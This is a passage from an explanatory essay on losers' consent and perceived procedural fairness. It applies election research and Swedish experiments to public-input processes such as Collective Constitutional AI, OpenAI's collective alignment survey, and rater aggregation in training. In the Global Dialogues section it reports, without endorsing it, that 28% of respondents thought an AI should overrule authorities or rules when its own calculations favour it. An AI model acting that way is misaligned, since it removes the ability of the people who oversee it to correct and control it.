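# Losers' consent and perceived fairness in collective decisions about AI behavior

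## What losers' consent is and why decisions about AI behavior need it

Losers' consent is the acceptance of a decision, and of the procedure behind it, by people who wanted a different outcome. Political scientists developed the idea for elections, but any group that votes on how an AI system should behave also needs the losing side to accept the result. Suppose a company asks a panel of 100 members of the public whether its AI assistant should, by default, discuss assisted dying with adults. The panel hears from doctors and disability campaigners, debates for a weekend and votes 62 to 38 in favor. The company adds the rule to its model specification, the written statement of how its model should behave. The assistant begins to answer such questions, and the 38 people who voted against the rule have to live with it.

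Some of them lose little, since they can avoid the subject. Others voted no because they fear what such a conversation might do to someone else, such as a depressed parent or a disabled person who already feels like a burden, and changing their own settings does not address that fear. Both groups count as losers, because researchers use the term outcome favorability for whether a decision matches what a person wanted, for selfish or unselfish reasons. People who would have voted no but were never asked also count, and they make up 38% of adults if the panel mirrors the public.

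### An idea from elections

The study of losers' consent goes back to Canada's 1988 general election. Canada had signed a free trade agreement with the United States, which both opposition parties were against. The Liberal majority in the Senate held up the legislation until voters could settle the matter in the election. The governing Conservatives won, although in the last week of the campaign 45% of Canadians opposed the agreement and 42% supported it. *Accepting the Election Outcome* (Nadeau and Blais, 1993) drew on a survey that asked voters afterwards whether the result had given the government the right to go ahead. Of the winners, 93% said yes, as did 58% of the losers.

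The 58% mattered most to Nadeau and Blais. Winners have every reason to like a system that has just given them what they wanted. In a passage quoted in *Emotions, Cognitions and Moderation*, a study of the Brexit referendum by Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan, Nadeau and Blais argue that losers have to accept as legitimate a procedure whose result they dislike. On this view, electoral democracy lasts only if a substantial share of losers do so. The other 42% are harder to interpret. Nadeau and Blais point out that some voters may have thought free trade belonged in a referendum, or may have objected to the first-past-the-post system, and still have believed in elections.

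In 2005 Christopher Anderson, Blais and three colleagues published *Losers' Consent*, a book that compared 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that hosted the project. They asked losers to accept the decision and "to play again next time", as quoted by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. *Political Parties and Loser's Consent in American Politics* quotes another phrase from the same book, that losers "affirm their allegiance to the political system". This is more demanding, since a person could take part in the next vote without feeling any allegiance.

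Neither wording requires losers to change their minds. The 38 can still think the rule is a mistake, campaign against it, and consent to it. Deliberation does not remove the need for consent either. In *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly*, Blais, Daoust and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a weekend citizens' assembly near Montreal, the closest parallel to the panel imagined here. They reasoned that people who hear the same evidence still weigh its consequences by their own values, so a final vote produces a majority and a minority, as an election does.

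### Why elections depend on it

Most people who obey a law they voted against do so without being forced. The sociologist Max Weber attributed this to their faith in the social order, which he thought produces steadier behavior than self-interest or habit does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). A government probably can't govern if it has to force everyone on the losing side to comply.

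In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski argues that rival forces can comply with rules they don't admire if they expect to take turns governing. He imagines them tossing a coin to decide who governs. In the short run, the losers would do better to rebel than to accept the toss. But if their chance of winning a later toss is large enough, and winning is worth enough to them, they do better to comply. The winners could refuse to toss again, but they would risk violent resistance. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses?* adds that with an election calendar, everyone knows another vote is coming and nobody knows who will win it.

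These explanations lead to different predictions about a loser who stops expecting to win. Someone who complied out of calculation no longer has a reason to comply, while someone who complied out of belief still does, at least for a while. This matters for a vote on a single rule. Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, note that an issue settled by referendum seldom returns to the agenda soon, so its losers may stay losers indefinitely, whereas the losers of an election get another chance at the next one. They expect a referendum loss to hurt more than an election loss when the issue matters a lot to the person, and perhaps less when it doesn't. Political scientist Peter Esaiasson told the science news service idw that decisions on fuel taxes, school closures or wind farms affect people more directly than losing an election does.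 A rule about assisted dying looks more like one of these decisions than like a change of government.

*Electoral Losers Revisited* (Esaiasson, 2011) found that in established democracies, winners typically become more supportive of the political system after an election, while losers' support at least holds steady. A gap in support between winners and losers can therefore arise partly or entirely because winners' support rose. This finding comes from well-run elections in countries long used to them, so it may not apply to a company's first public panel, which has no such history.

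### Belief in legitimacy and moral legitimacy

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "legitimacy", which has a descriptive meaning and a moral one. In the descriptive sense, an institution is legitimate if people believe it is. Kern and colleagues use the psychologist Tom Tyler's definition of legitimacy as the property that leads people to believe an authority or arrangement is "appropriate, proper, and just". Surveys can measure that belief, but they can't establish whether an authority is legitimate in the moral sense, which means that it has the right to decide.

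Philosophers distinguish effective authority, the power to get people to do things, from legitimate authority, the right to do so. A company that trains a model has effective authority over it, but people have to argue about whether the company ought to decide how millions of people may talk to a machine about death or hand that decision to 100 strangers. The philosopher John Rawls held that legitimacy demands less than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. The 38 can therefore coherently believe that the rule is wrong and that the panel had the right to make it.

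People can be mistaken about whether an authority is legitimate, whether they accept it or reject it. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of research on fair procedures, warns that people's attachment to respectful treatment leaves them open to manipulation, since an authority can treat them respectfully and still keep the benefits for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tommie Shelby's observation that oppressed minorities often deny the legitimacy of institutions because they rightly see the social order as unjust. In such cases, their refusal is evidence about the institution. The same entry gives David Beetham's objection to relying on belief alone, which is that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe it is legitimate. It is useful for an organizer to learn that most of the 38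 thought the panel fair, but the organizer must still justify who sat on it, what question it answered and why a simple majority was enough.

### Where research on fair procedures came from

Psychologists first approached the subject through courtroom procedure. Before the 1970s, those who studied justice looked mainly at distributive justice, or how people respond to the fairness of outcomes. Lind and Tyler's *Early Research in Procedural Justice* (1988) credits the psychologist John Thibaut, the legal scholar Laurens Walker and their colleagues with the first systematic work on procedures and with the term "procedural justice". Thibaut and Walker, whose main book appeared in 1975, distinguished decision control, the power to shape the final outcome, from process control, the power to shape what evidence and argument the decider hears. Parties who bargain keep both, while parties to an idealized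 adversarial trial keep only process control. (A member of the assisted-dying panel has process control and a hundredth of the decision control, while a user outside the room has neither.) Lind and Tyler then argued that people value being heard and treated with respect both for any influence it brings and for what it tells them about their standing in the group. The field's central claim is that people care a great deal about how an authority reaches a decision, even when the decision goes against them. Lind goes further in his summary on Duke University's *Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* page, writing that fairness judgments often affect people's reactions to authorities more than outcomes do, though researchers dispute how much a fair procedure can increase acceptance.

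This research measures perceived procedural fairness, which is how fair a person judges the making of a decision to have been. This is separate from the procedural arrangement, which is whether a referendum, a panel or a committee of experts decided. Two members of the same panel can disagree about whether it was fair, and their disagreement may reflect which of them won the vote. Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan describe one mechanism that psychologists have proposed, in which losers relieve the discomfort of defeat by thinking less of the process, while winners come to think more of it.

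### What a model specification does

OpenAI calls its model specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its model Claude a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which hold until someone gives a different instruction. Hard rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those on conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm. The panel's rule is a default, so under a scheme like OpenAI's, the developer of an app for a religious charity could switch the topic off for all its users, and a user could tell the assistant to avoid the subject. These options help people who voted no because of how the rule would affect them, but do much less for those who were worried about other people.

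Company staff train the model toward each document, rather than having the model execute it like code. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) lists two of the uses: producing synthetic data, meaning artificially generated text for the model to learn from, and ranking responses, which lets training favor some answers over others. OpenAI names people as the primary audience of its Model Spec, while the primary audience of the 84-page constitution is Claude, as Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

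Training does not make a model follow the text exactly. OpenAI says that training may lag behind a new version, can teach the wrong behavior by accident, and cannot cover every situation, and that a model may generalize in unintended ways. So the 38 might accept the rule as the panel worded it and then find that the assistant goes further than the wording allows. A published specification at least lets them check whether that behavior is a training fault or the intended policy.

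### Why a company would need the consent of the outvoted

The classic argument for losers' consent comes from states, which need losers to obey because they could otherwise break the law or take up arms. This part of the argument applies poorly to a company, which doesn't need the 38 who lost to do anything, because the assistant will more or less follow the rule whether they like it or not.

The second of Anderson and colleagues' demands applies better to decisions about AI. People who lose a vote about an AI system can stop using it, press lawmakers to take the question away from the company, or decline an invitation to the next panel. If they drop out, the next panel will be less representative of the public, and its majority votes will be a less reliable guide to what the public would accept. OpenAI argues that much of model behavior involves questions on which no single moral answer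 commands everyone's agreement, and that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. If that is right, some people will keep losing these votes even as models improve.

The prospect of winning next time is weaker in decisions about AI behavior than in elections. OpenAI revises its Model Spec in response to public feedback, internal problems, policy changes and new products. But submitting feedback doesn't give the losers another vote, and the company decides when to reopen a question. In Przeworski's terms, the losers know there may be another coin toss, but not when it will happen or who will toss the coin. A company can partly address this by setting a date for the next vote.

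### The decision, the procedure and the institution

"Do the losers accept it?" is ambiguous, because "it" can mean at least three things. Kern and colleagues keep them apart as acceptance of the decision, the legitimacy of the procedure and the legitimacy of the political system. For the panel they come out roughly like this:

| What a loser judges | Accepting it | Rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Living with the rule on assisted dying | Demanding that the company drop the rule now |
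| The procedure | Granting that a panel vote was a fair way to settle the question | Objecting that the panel was skewed, or that 62% was too thin a majority |
| The institution | Continuing to see the company and its panels as fit to decide such things | Refusing to take part again, or asking the legislature to take over |

Decision acceptance, in the first row, is the willingness to accept and comply with one particular decision. It can exist without the rest. For example, a member of the 38 might accept the decision out of resignation, believing that the company will do what it likes anyway. An organizer who asks only about the rule will mistake this resignation for consent.

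The Brexit referendum shows how people can judge a decision, the procedure behind it and the institution differently. Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan recount that more than 4.1 million people signed a petition for a second referendum under new rules requiring a 60% majority and a 75% turnout. The signatories rejected both the decision and the procedure, since they wanted a different threshold after seeing the result. But they petitioned the government for another vote, which fell short of rejecting the institution.

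Political scientists call support for the institution diffuse support, a general attachment that does not depend on liking its latest decision. The term is David Easton's, and his *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975) contrasts it with specific support, which is satisfaction with what the authorities have lately done. *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?* (Blais, Bol and Plescia, 2026) describes diffuse support as a reservoir that has to be deep enough to absorb shocks. It also notes that citizens can be dissatisfied with how democracy works without being willing to contest a result, so a low satisfaction score does not prove that consent has failed.

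People's goodwill toward an institution can run out. Easton, writing just after Watergate, worried that Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents. People could similarly move from thinking that an AI company's panel got a decision wrong to thinking that all such panels are for show. This may not take much, because on most matters the panel is not the final authority. At OpenAI, for example, anyone on the staff can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. A panelist on the losing side might think well of the other 99 members and still deny that the company had the right to put the question to them.

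## Finding out who loses when AI behavior is decided collectively

The assisted-dying panel had 38 known losers, because its members voted on a single rule and the organizer counted the votes. In real processes, the losers are rarely this easy to identify. Organizers reword, merge and drop proposals, company staff review what is left, and training turns the text into behavior. People can lose at any of these steps, and often different people lose at each one.

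An organizer can list them by following the process in the order in which it ran:

1. Write down every proposal, including those that failed and those that moderators removed. For each one, record who wanted a different result. These are the outvoted groups.
2. Compare what participants asked for with what the company adopted. Add the people whose view was popular but did not make it into the text, and note the company's reason.
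3. Find out how the developer combined people's ratings in training, and whose ratings had little or no effect.
4. Go through the recruitment criteria and note whom each one kept out. Then add people whom the rule affects even though they never use the system.

The votes and the final text are enough to identify the voters who lost. Identifying the raters who lost requires training data that records each rater's judgments separately. There is no record of the views of people who were never asked.

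### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research lab that experiments with public participation in technology decisions, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The resulting models are long out of date, but *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) records the steps in enough detail for an outsider to work out who lost.

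A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. Two screening questions admitted only people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it, because trial runs without the screening produced too much nonsense. Huang and colleagues assumed the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had not, and many people who have heard of a product don't discuss it or read about it.

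Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements and can add their own. The organizers supplied 21 seed statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and proposals that training could not carry out, which left 275 statements. For example, it removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing, so the person who proposed it lost because of a moderator's decision rather than a vote.

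Polis then sorted participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people (counted before the researchers removed invalid entries). The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it, so strong dissent in either group could exclude it. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, and at least half of the statements fell below it. The length of Anthropic's constitution set the cut-off, not a decision about how much agreement was enough, and a longer constitution would have meant including more statements.

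Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions for the model to choose or compare responses by some quality. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, concedes that keeping duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that the team isn't sure it made the right trade-off.

Some of the losers were in the majority. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that covers digital participation, reports that 56% of participants wanted the AI to prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, while 25% did not. It also reports that 58% wanted the AI to address historical injustices and systemic biases, with 27% against. Neither statement went into the constitution, because the two opinion groups were too far apart on them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That description fits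 the principles that passed, but on these two statements the minority prevailed.

On another question, both sides lost because the researchers dropped both statements for lack of consensus. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers left the model to balance conflicting principles. The organizers had written all four divisive statements as seeds, and without them the voting might not have revealed these disagreements.

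Other people lost because they were outvoted. Some wanted AI not to be trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, or wanted it to have emotion, but too few participants agreed. Anyone who voted against a statement that passed also ended up with a rule they opposed. This could happen to quite a few people, since a statement could pass even if 28% of one opinion group withheld agreement. One adopted principle favors the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked the model trained on the public constitution for a very scary story about death, it declined. A model trained in the same way on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story.

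The voting record only partly identifies the people who lost. Each participant voted on a few dozen statements, so most participants' views on any one statement are unknown. The researchers also chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly because they did not want to claim that some participants spoke for others like them. That choice was defensible, but it means their analysis can't show whether the losers were disproportionately old, poor or rural.

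Huang and colleagues describe no attempt to ask the losers whether they accepted the result. The web page had an optional feedback form, which drew no reports of bad experiences, but people used the page to vote on statements before the constitution existed. They also argue that low polarization makes subgroups less likely to reject the principles. This is plausible, but it is based on how people voted, not on how anyone reacted to the outcome.

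The losers also had little to accept. Participants had been told in the instructions that their rules would directly instruct a chatbot that would be widely used, but according to Democracy Technologies, the model remained experimental and the public could not use it. The outcome on marginalized communities therefore made no practical difference to either side.

### OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025

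OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

Participants ranked sample responses rather than voting on rules. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because the ideal answer was a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained the ranking, and wrote criteria for judging the responses. To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that ranked the same responses according to the document. Participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

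The average shows little about who lost. It would be 80% if everyone disagreed with the ranker on a fifth of the comparisons, but also if a fifth of the participants disagreed with it every time and bore all the losses. Only the individual rankings can show which happened.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the crowd. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as how the crowd would want the model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the answers of a much larger crowd. OpenAI focused on preferences the crowd shared and left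 disagreement among participants for future research, so it did not study the people who were outvoted.

Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that a ranking exercise can't reveal. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, and least likely to change the rules it sets above developers and users.

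OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's digest of the announcement, reproduces one of the adopted changes. Where the old text allowed "general persuasive political content", the new text allows political content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. Many participants wanted to go further and let the model tailor political content, but OpenAI refused, citing the risk of large-scale individualized political targeting. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its intentions but deferred it pending more research and product work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same two decisions.

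Phrases like "many participants" and "a large share" don't necessarily mean a majority, so OpenAI may have overruled most participants or only a sizable minority. An organizer who declines a popular proposal needs to count its supporters to know how many people lost.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for not simply following the rankings. Participants judged each prompt in isolation, so they could support erotica without having to think about children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. But this also means they never got to hear and answer OpenAI's objections.

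OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants, and it acknowledges that it may have misread what they wanted. It had not identified the losers, and it reports no survey of whether they accepted the outcome. It published the data, so outsiders can look for the losers themselves.

### Public input reported in 2026

The public-input work that developers have reported in 2026 has mostly produced data and advice rather than decisions on particular rules. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset, released in January, that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria from the crowd for judging responses. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that the researchers had held back. The criteria help identify losers because they show why people preferred a response. Two people may both dislike an answer about assisted dying, one because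 it is too long and the other because it could endanger someone. Their criteria would show this difference even if their rankings were the same. But the dataset does not adopt or reject any rule, so participants had no result to accept.

In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in a forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a page updated in March 2026, lists the guiding questions, which were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft also took part, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the forum as the first of its kind across the industry. Participants answering such open questions give advice, so those with unpopular views can't point to a decision that went against them.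 Each of the six companies can use the advice or ignore it.

Losers become even harder to trace when the results pass through several organizations. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used findings from its Global Dialogues, which gather public views on AI. In the Dialogues, 28% of participants thought an AI system should overrule existing authorities or rules when its own calculations point to a better result. If a developer read that figure and wrote the opposite into its specification, those 28% would have lost, but they would have no way of knowing that their answers had been used. The Project planned to make the Dialogues permanent in 2026.

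### Raters who lose in training

Developers also shape a model by asking people to compare its responses and training it on their answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they pool the comparisons without regard to who made them. They usually train a second model to predict which response people prefer, then adjust the main model toward responses that the second model scores highly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of studies showing that this method can give minority groups too little weight.

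Suppose that 62 of 100 raters prefer an answer that discusses assisted dying, and 38 prefer one that declines to. A model trained hard enough on their pooled ratings will give the first answer almost every time, not 62% of the time. The 38 have lost much as they did on the panel, though without a vote.

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer an exact way to define the losers. They compare what a person gets from the trained model with what the same person would get if the model chose between two responses at random. They write the welfare of person *n* as *Uₙ = θₙ · ψ*, where *θₙ* lists how much the person values each feature of a response and *ψ* summarizes how far the model's choices deliver those features. If *Uₙ* is negative, the person would have done better with random choices. The formula assumes that the value of a response is the sum of the values of its features, which is a strong assumption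 for something like an answer about death. It also requires separate data for each person, which is lost when data are pooled anonymously.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the handling of disagreement between raters changes a trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and in 85.3% of cases their scores differed by at least one point on a five-point scale.

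The researchers then processed the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each version. The table shows how much the models' toxicity changed after this training, so a more negative number means less toxic output.

| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
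| Use one rater's score | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging did nearly as well, probably because an average still reflects dissenting scores, which a majority vote discards. In this experiment, majority voting did more damage to minority views than averaging did, although people often complain that training "averages away" those views.

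The amount of data may explain part of the pattern. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so the version that required full agreement could have kept only about 15% of them. This is less of a concern when comparing averaging with majority voting, since both reduce each response to a single score.

Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that the losing raters got what they wanted. Ali and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, score the outputs, and did not ask the original raters about them. Raters who had found the responses harmless may well have preferred a less cautious model. Men, for example, rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced somewhat less toxic output than models trained on men's. Some raters lose whichever set of ratings a developer uses. But it is better to identify them by how they rated than by demographic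 group, because raters within each group often disagreed too. Agreement on toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement.

### People nobody asked

The people who never took part are probably the largest group of losers, and recruitment criteria can help identify some of them. The 2023 exercise left out everyone outside the United States and everyone who had not recently talked and read about generative AI. The 2025 survey left out people who could not read English. These criteria had practical reasons, but people who don't follow the news about AI may well want different things from an assistant than people who do.

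Rules about AI behavior also affect people who do not use the AI. A voter who receives a manipulative message written with a chatbot has a stake in the rule on political content. OpenAI notes that its survey captured individual preferences on specific prompts and may not have reflected wider effects such as targeted persuasion. Participants could have considered such voters, but the survey's design did not ensure it.

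In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public. They suggest that advocacy groups, other civil society organizations or regulators could represent people who can't easily take part. For the assisted-dying rule, a disability organization could represent disabled people who never use the assistant by explaining what they stand to lose, but it could not consent for them.

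Bachmann and colleagues also treat the public as having an interest in whether a system is built at all. Both exercises took the chatbot for granted, so anyone who thought that a company should not offer one could not vote for that and lost by default.

### How these processes differ from elections

An election result binds the current government, but in the AI exercises the company kept the last word. Anthropic agreed only to train an experimental model, and OpenAI put every proposal through its own review. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans rank their concerns about AI, with OpenAI as a "committed audience". Democracy Technologies reports that OpenAI expressed support for public input in response but set out no specific steps. People who lose in such a process might accept being outvoted by other participants but still resent being overruled by the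 company. But a company's veto can also protect people who had no vote, such as the targets of political persuasion.

The next vote has no fixed date, and the rules can change in the meantime. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a Model Spec update on August 18, 2026 that clarified, among other things, the principles on relationships between the assistant and teenagers and on handling false premises. The notice doesn't mention public input. Changes like this can give losers what they wanted, or take away what winners had won, without another vote.

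A company with users around the world also has no list of eligible voters, as an election does, so it is less clear what counts as a majority. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, and a different mix of countries might have produced a different majority. OpenAI expects cultural divides on which no single default will satisfy everyone. It has raised the possibility of offering several defaults, which is not an option for voters choosing one government.

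Users who dislike a rule can leave, which is much easier than emigrating after an election, but this doesn't help people who were never users. Those who leave may not be able to find out what rules another company's model follows. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents that specify a model's values for training. Leaving also makes losers harder to count, because someone who cancels a subscription over a rule looks the same in the company's figures as someone who lost interest.

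Finally, voters in an election know how they voted and learn who won. Participants in OpenAI's survey ranked responses, and OpenAI worked out the rules afterwards, so even they may not know which side of a rule they were on. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI wrote that earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people "directly informed some modifications", but it didn't say which ones. Outside such studies, people whose online reviews or location data help to build AI systems often don't see their contributions as valuable, or even as work, as Bachmann and colleagues point out. They may have little reason to ask what rules a developer has chosen. If people don't know that they lost, their silence doesn't show that they accept the result. If Anthropic had released its 2023 model, a user who asked for a scary story and got a refusal would probably have blamed the software, without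 knowing that there had been a vote.

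## How much acceptance a fair procedure can win

The organizer can't give the 38 panelists who voted against the assisted-dying rule the outcome they wanted without taking it away from the other 62, but can still choose how the decision is made. Researchers disagree about how much that choice affects acceptance. In most experiments on policy decisions, people's willingness to accept a result depends much more on whether they like it than on who decided or how. But losers do judge some procedures fairer than others, which may matter to an organizer who needs them to come back for the next vote.

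### The case for fair procedures

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) quotes Tom Tyler's advice that authorities act "in ways that encourage judgments that they are using just procedures". Tyler and other procedural justice researchers argue that a fair procedure makes people more willing to accept a decision because it shows them respect and suggests that they can trust the authority. People who can't tell whether an outcome is fair can also judge the procedure instead. These researchers add that people who experience fair procedures develop a personal obligation over time to accept decisions, including ones they dislike.

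*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) summarizes Tyler's view that people see an authority as legitimate when its procedures are fair, its decisions are good, it treats people well, and they trust its motives. People then comply and cooperate more readily. On this view, a fair procedure is most valuable to an authority when it has to announce a decision that people won't like.

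Most of the supporting research concerns what Esaiasson and colleagues call implementation decisions, in which an authority deals with one person, for example by refusing a building permit. Procedures may matter less for policy decisions, such as a rule on assisted dying, which affect many people at once. When the team surveyed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness in 2009, only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure, and only three of those measured acceptance of the decision. The other articles could show that people who think a procedure is fair also tend to accept the result, but not that changing the procedure would change anyone's acceptance.

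### A model with four paths

To fill the gap, Esaiasson and colleagues put the procedural arrangement, the outcome, perceived fairness and acceptance into a single causal model with four paths:

- **A**, from the arrangement to perceived fairness: how much fairer people think the process is when, say, a panel decides instead of company staff.
- **B**, from perceived fairness to acceptance: how much more willing people are to accept a decision when they think the process was fair.
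- **C**, from the outcome to perceived fairness: how much fairer the process looks to people who got what they wanted.
- **D**, from the outcome to acceptance: how much more willing people are to accept a decision simply because they like it.

The arrangement affects acceptance only through perceived fairness, so its effect is *A × B*. The outcome affects acceptance both directly (*D*) and through perceived fairness (*C × B*), so its total effect is *D + C × B*.

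Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that fairness and acceptance both run from 0 to 1, and that A = 0.20, B = 0.50, C = 0.15 and D = 0.125. Replacing a staff decision with a panel vote then raises acceptance by 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. Winning raises it by 0.125 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.20, which is twice as much. If someone who loses a staff decision has an acceptance score of 0.50, the other scores follow:

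| Invented acceptance scores | Staff decide | Panel votes |
|---|---|---|
| Loser | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Winner | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The example also shows how researchers could study the same people and reach opposite conclusions. B is four times as large as D, so a survey that asks people how fair the process was and whether they accept the result will suggest that fairness matters far more than the outcome. But an organizer can influence perceived fairness only by changing the arrangement, and here a complete change moves it by just 0.20. Some of the remaining differences in perceived fairness come from winning or losing.

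### Twenty-seven experiments in Sweden

Esaiasson and colleagues estimated all four paths in 27 experiments. In 18 of them, people read an imaginary case, such as their municipality deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools, and said which outcome they wanted. They then read what the decision was and whether citizens in a referendum, local politicians or expert administrators had made it.

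The other nine took place in high school classes. The researchers gave the classes an average of about $290 each and had them decide whether to donate the money to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. Each class discussed the choice for about twenty minutes, then decided by a procedure that the researchers had assigned at random.

Afterwards, everyone rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were "to accept and comply with the decision". The researchers converted both seven-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. In one experiment, with travelers at Gothenburg's central station, a referendum raised acceptance by 0.10 compared with a decision by experts, while getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.40. On the original scale, these effects are about 0.6 and 2.4 points.

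The team describes the effect of the outcome as consistently about twice that of the procedure, but its published figures mostly show a wider gap. The outcome had a statistically significant effect on acceptance in all 27 experiments, while the procedure had one in seven. In only one experiment was the outcome's effect less than twice the procedure's. Simple averages of the published effects look like this:

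| What the researchers compared | Experiments | Average effect of procedure | Average effect of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vote or expert administrators | 8 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Direct vote or representatives | 7 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Two versions of the same arrangement | 12 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Esaiasson and colleagues think that letting people vote directly is probably the most effective arrangement a democratic authority has for winning acceptance, but it added only about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. Acceptance rarely depended on whether experts or elected representatives made the decision.

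The 12 experiments in the last row varied details such as secret or open voting, high or low turnout, and whether people could discuss the question first. The largest effect came from interference. In some classes, the experimenter took the side that had lost the first vote and forced a second one, and acceptance was 0.135 lower there than in the other classes. A company that reruns a vote until it gets the answer it prefers should expect a similar reaction. In the imaginary version, choosing representatives by lot, as organizers of citizens' panels do, seems to have looked less fair than electing them, but it made no clear difference to perceived fairness in the classrooms.

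In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got the outcome they wanted judged the process significantly fairer, and the outcome often affected their judgment at least as much as the arrangement did. The same thing happens when AI is part of the process. A participant in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". So if the 38 tell the organizer that the panel was unfair, their complaint partly reflects the fact that they lost.

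Students and travelers don't represent a whole country, and a ban on religious symbols was not a live issue for most of them. The team therefore ran one more experiment, with a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults, on whether to ban begging in their municipality, which was then a national controversy. A referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.12 compared with a decision by the local council, but it raised acceptance by only 0.02, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.42.

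### How far to trust the Swedish figures

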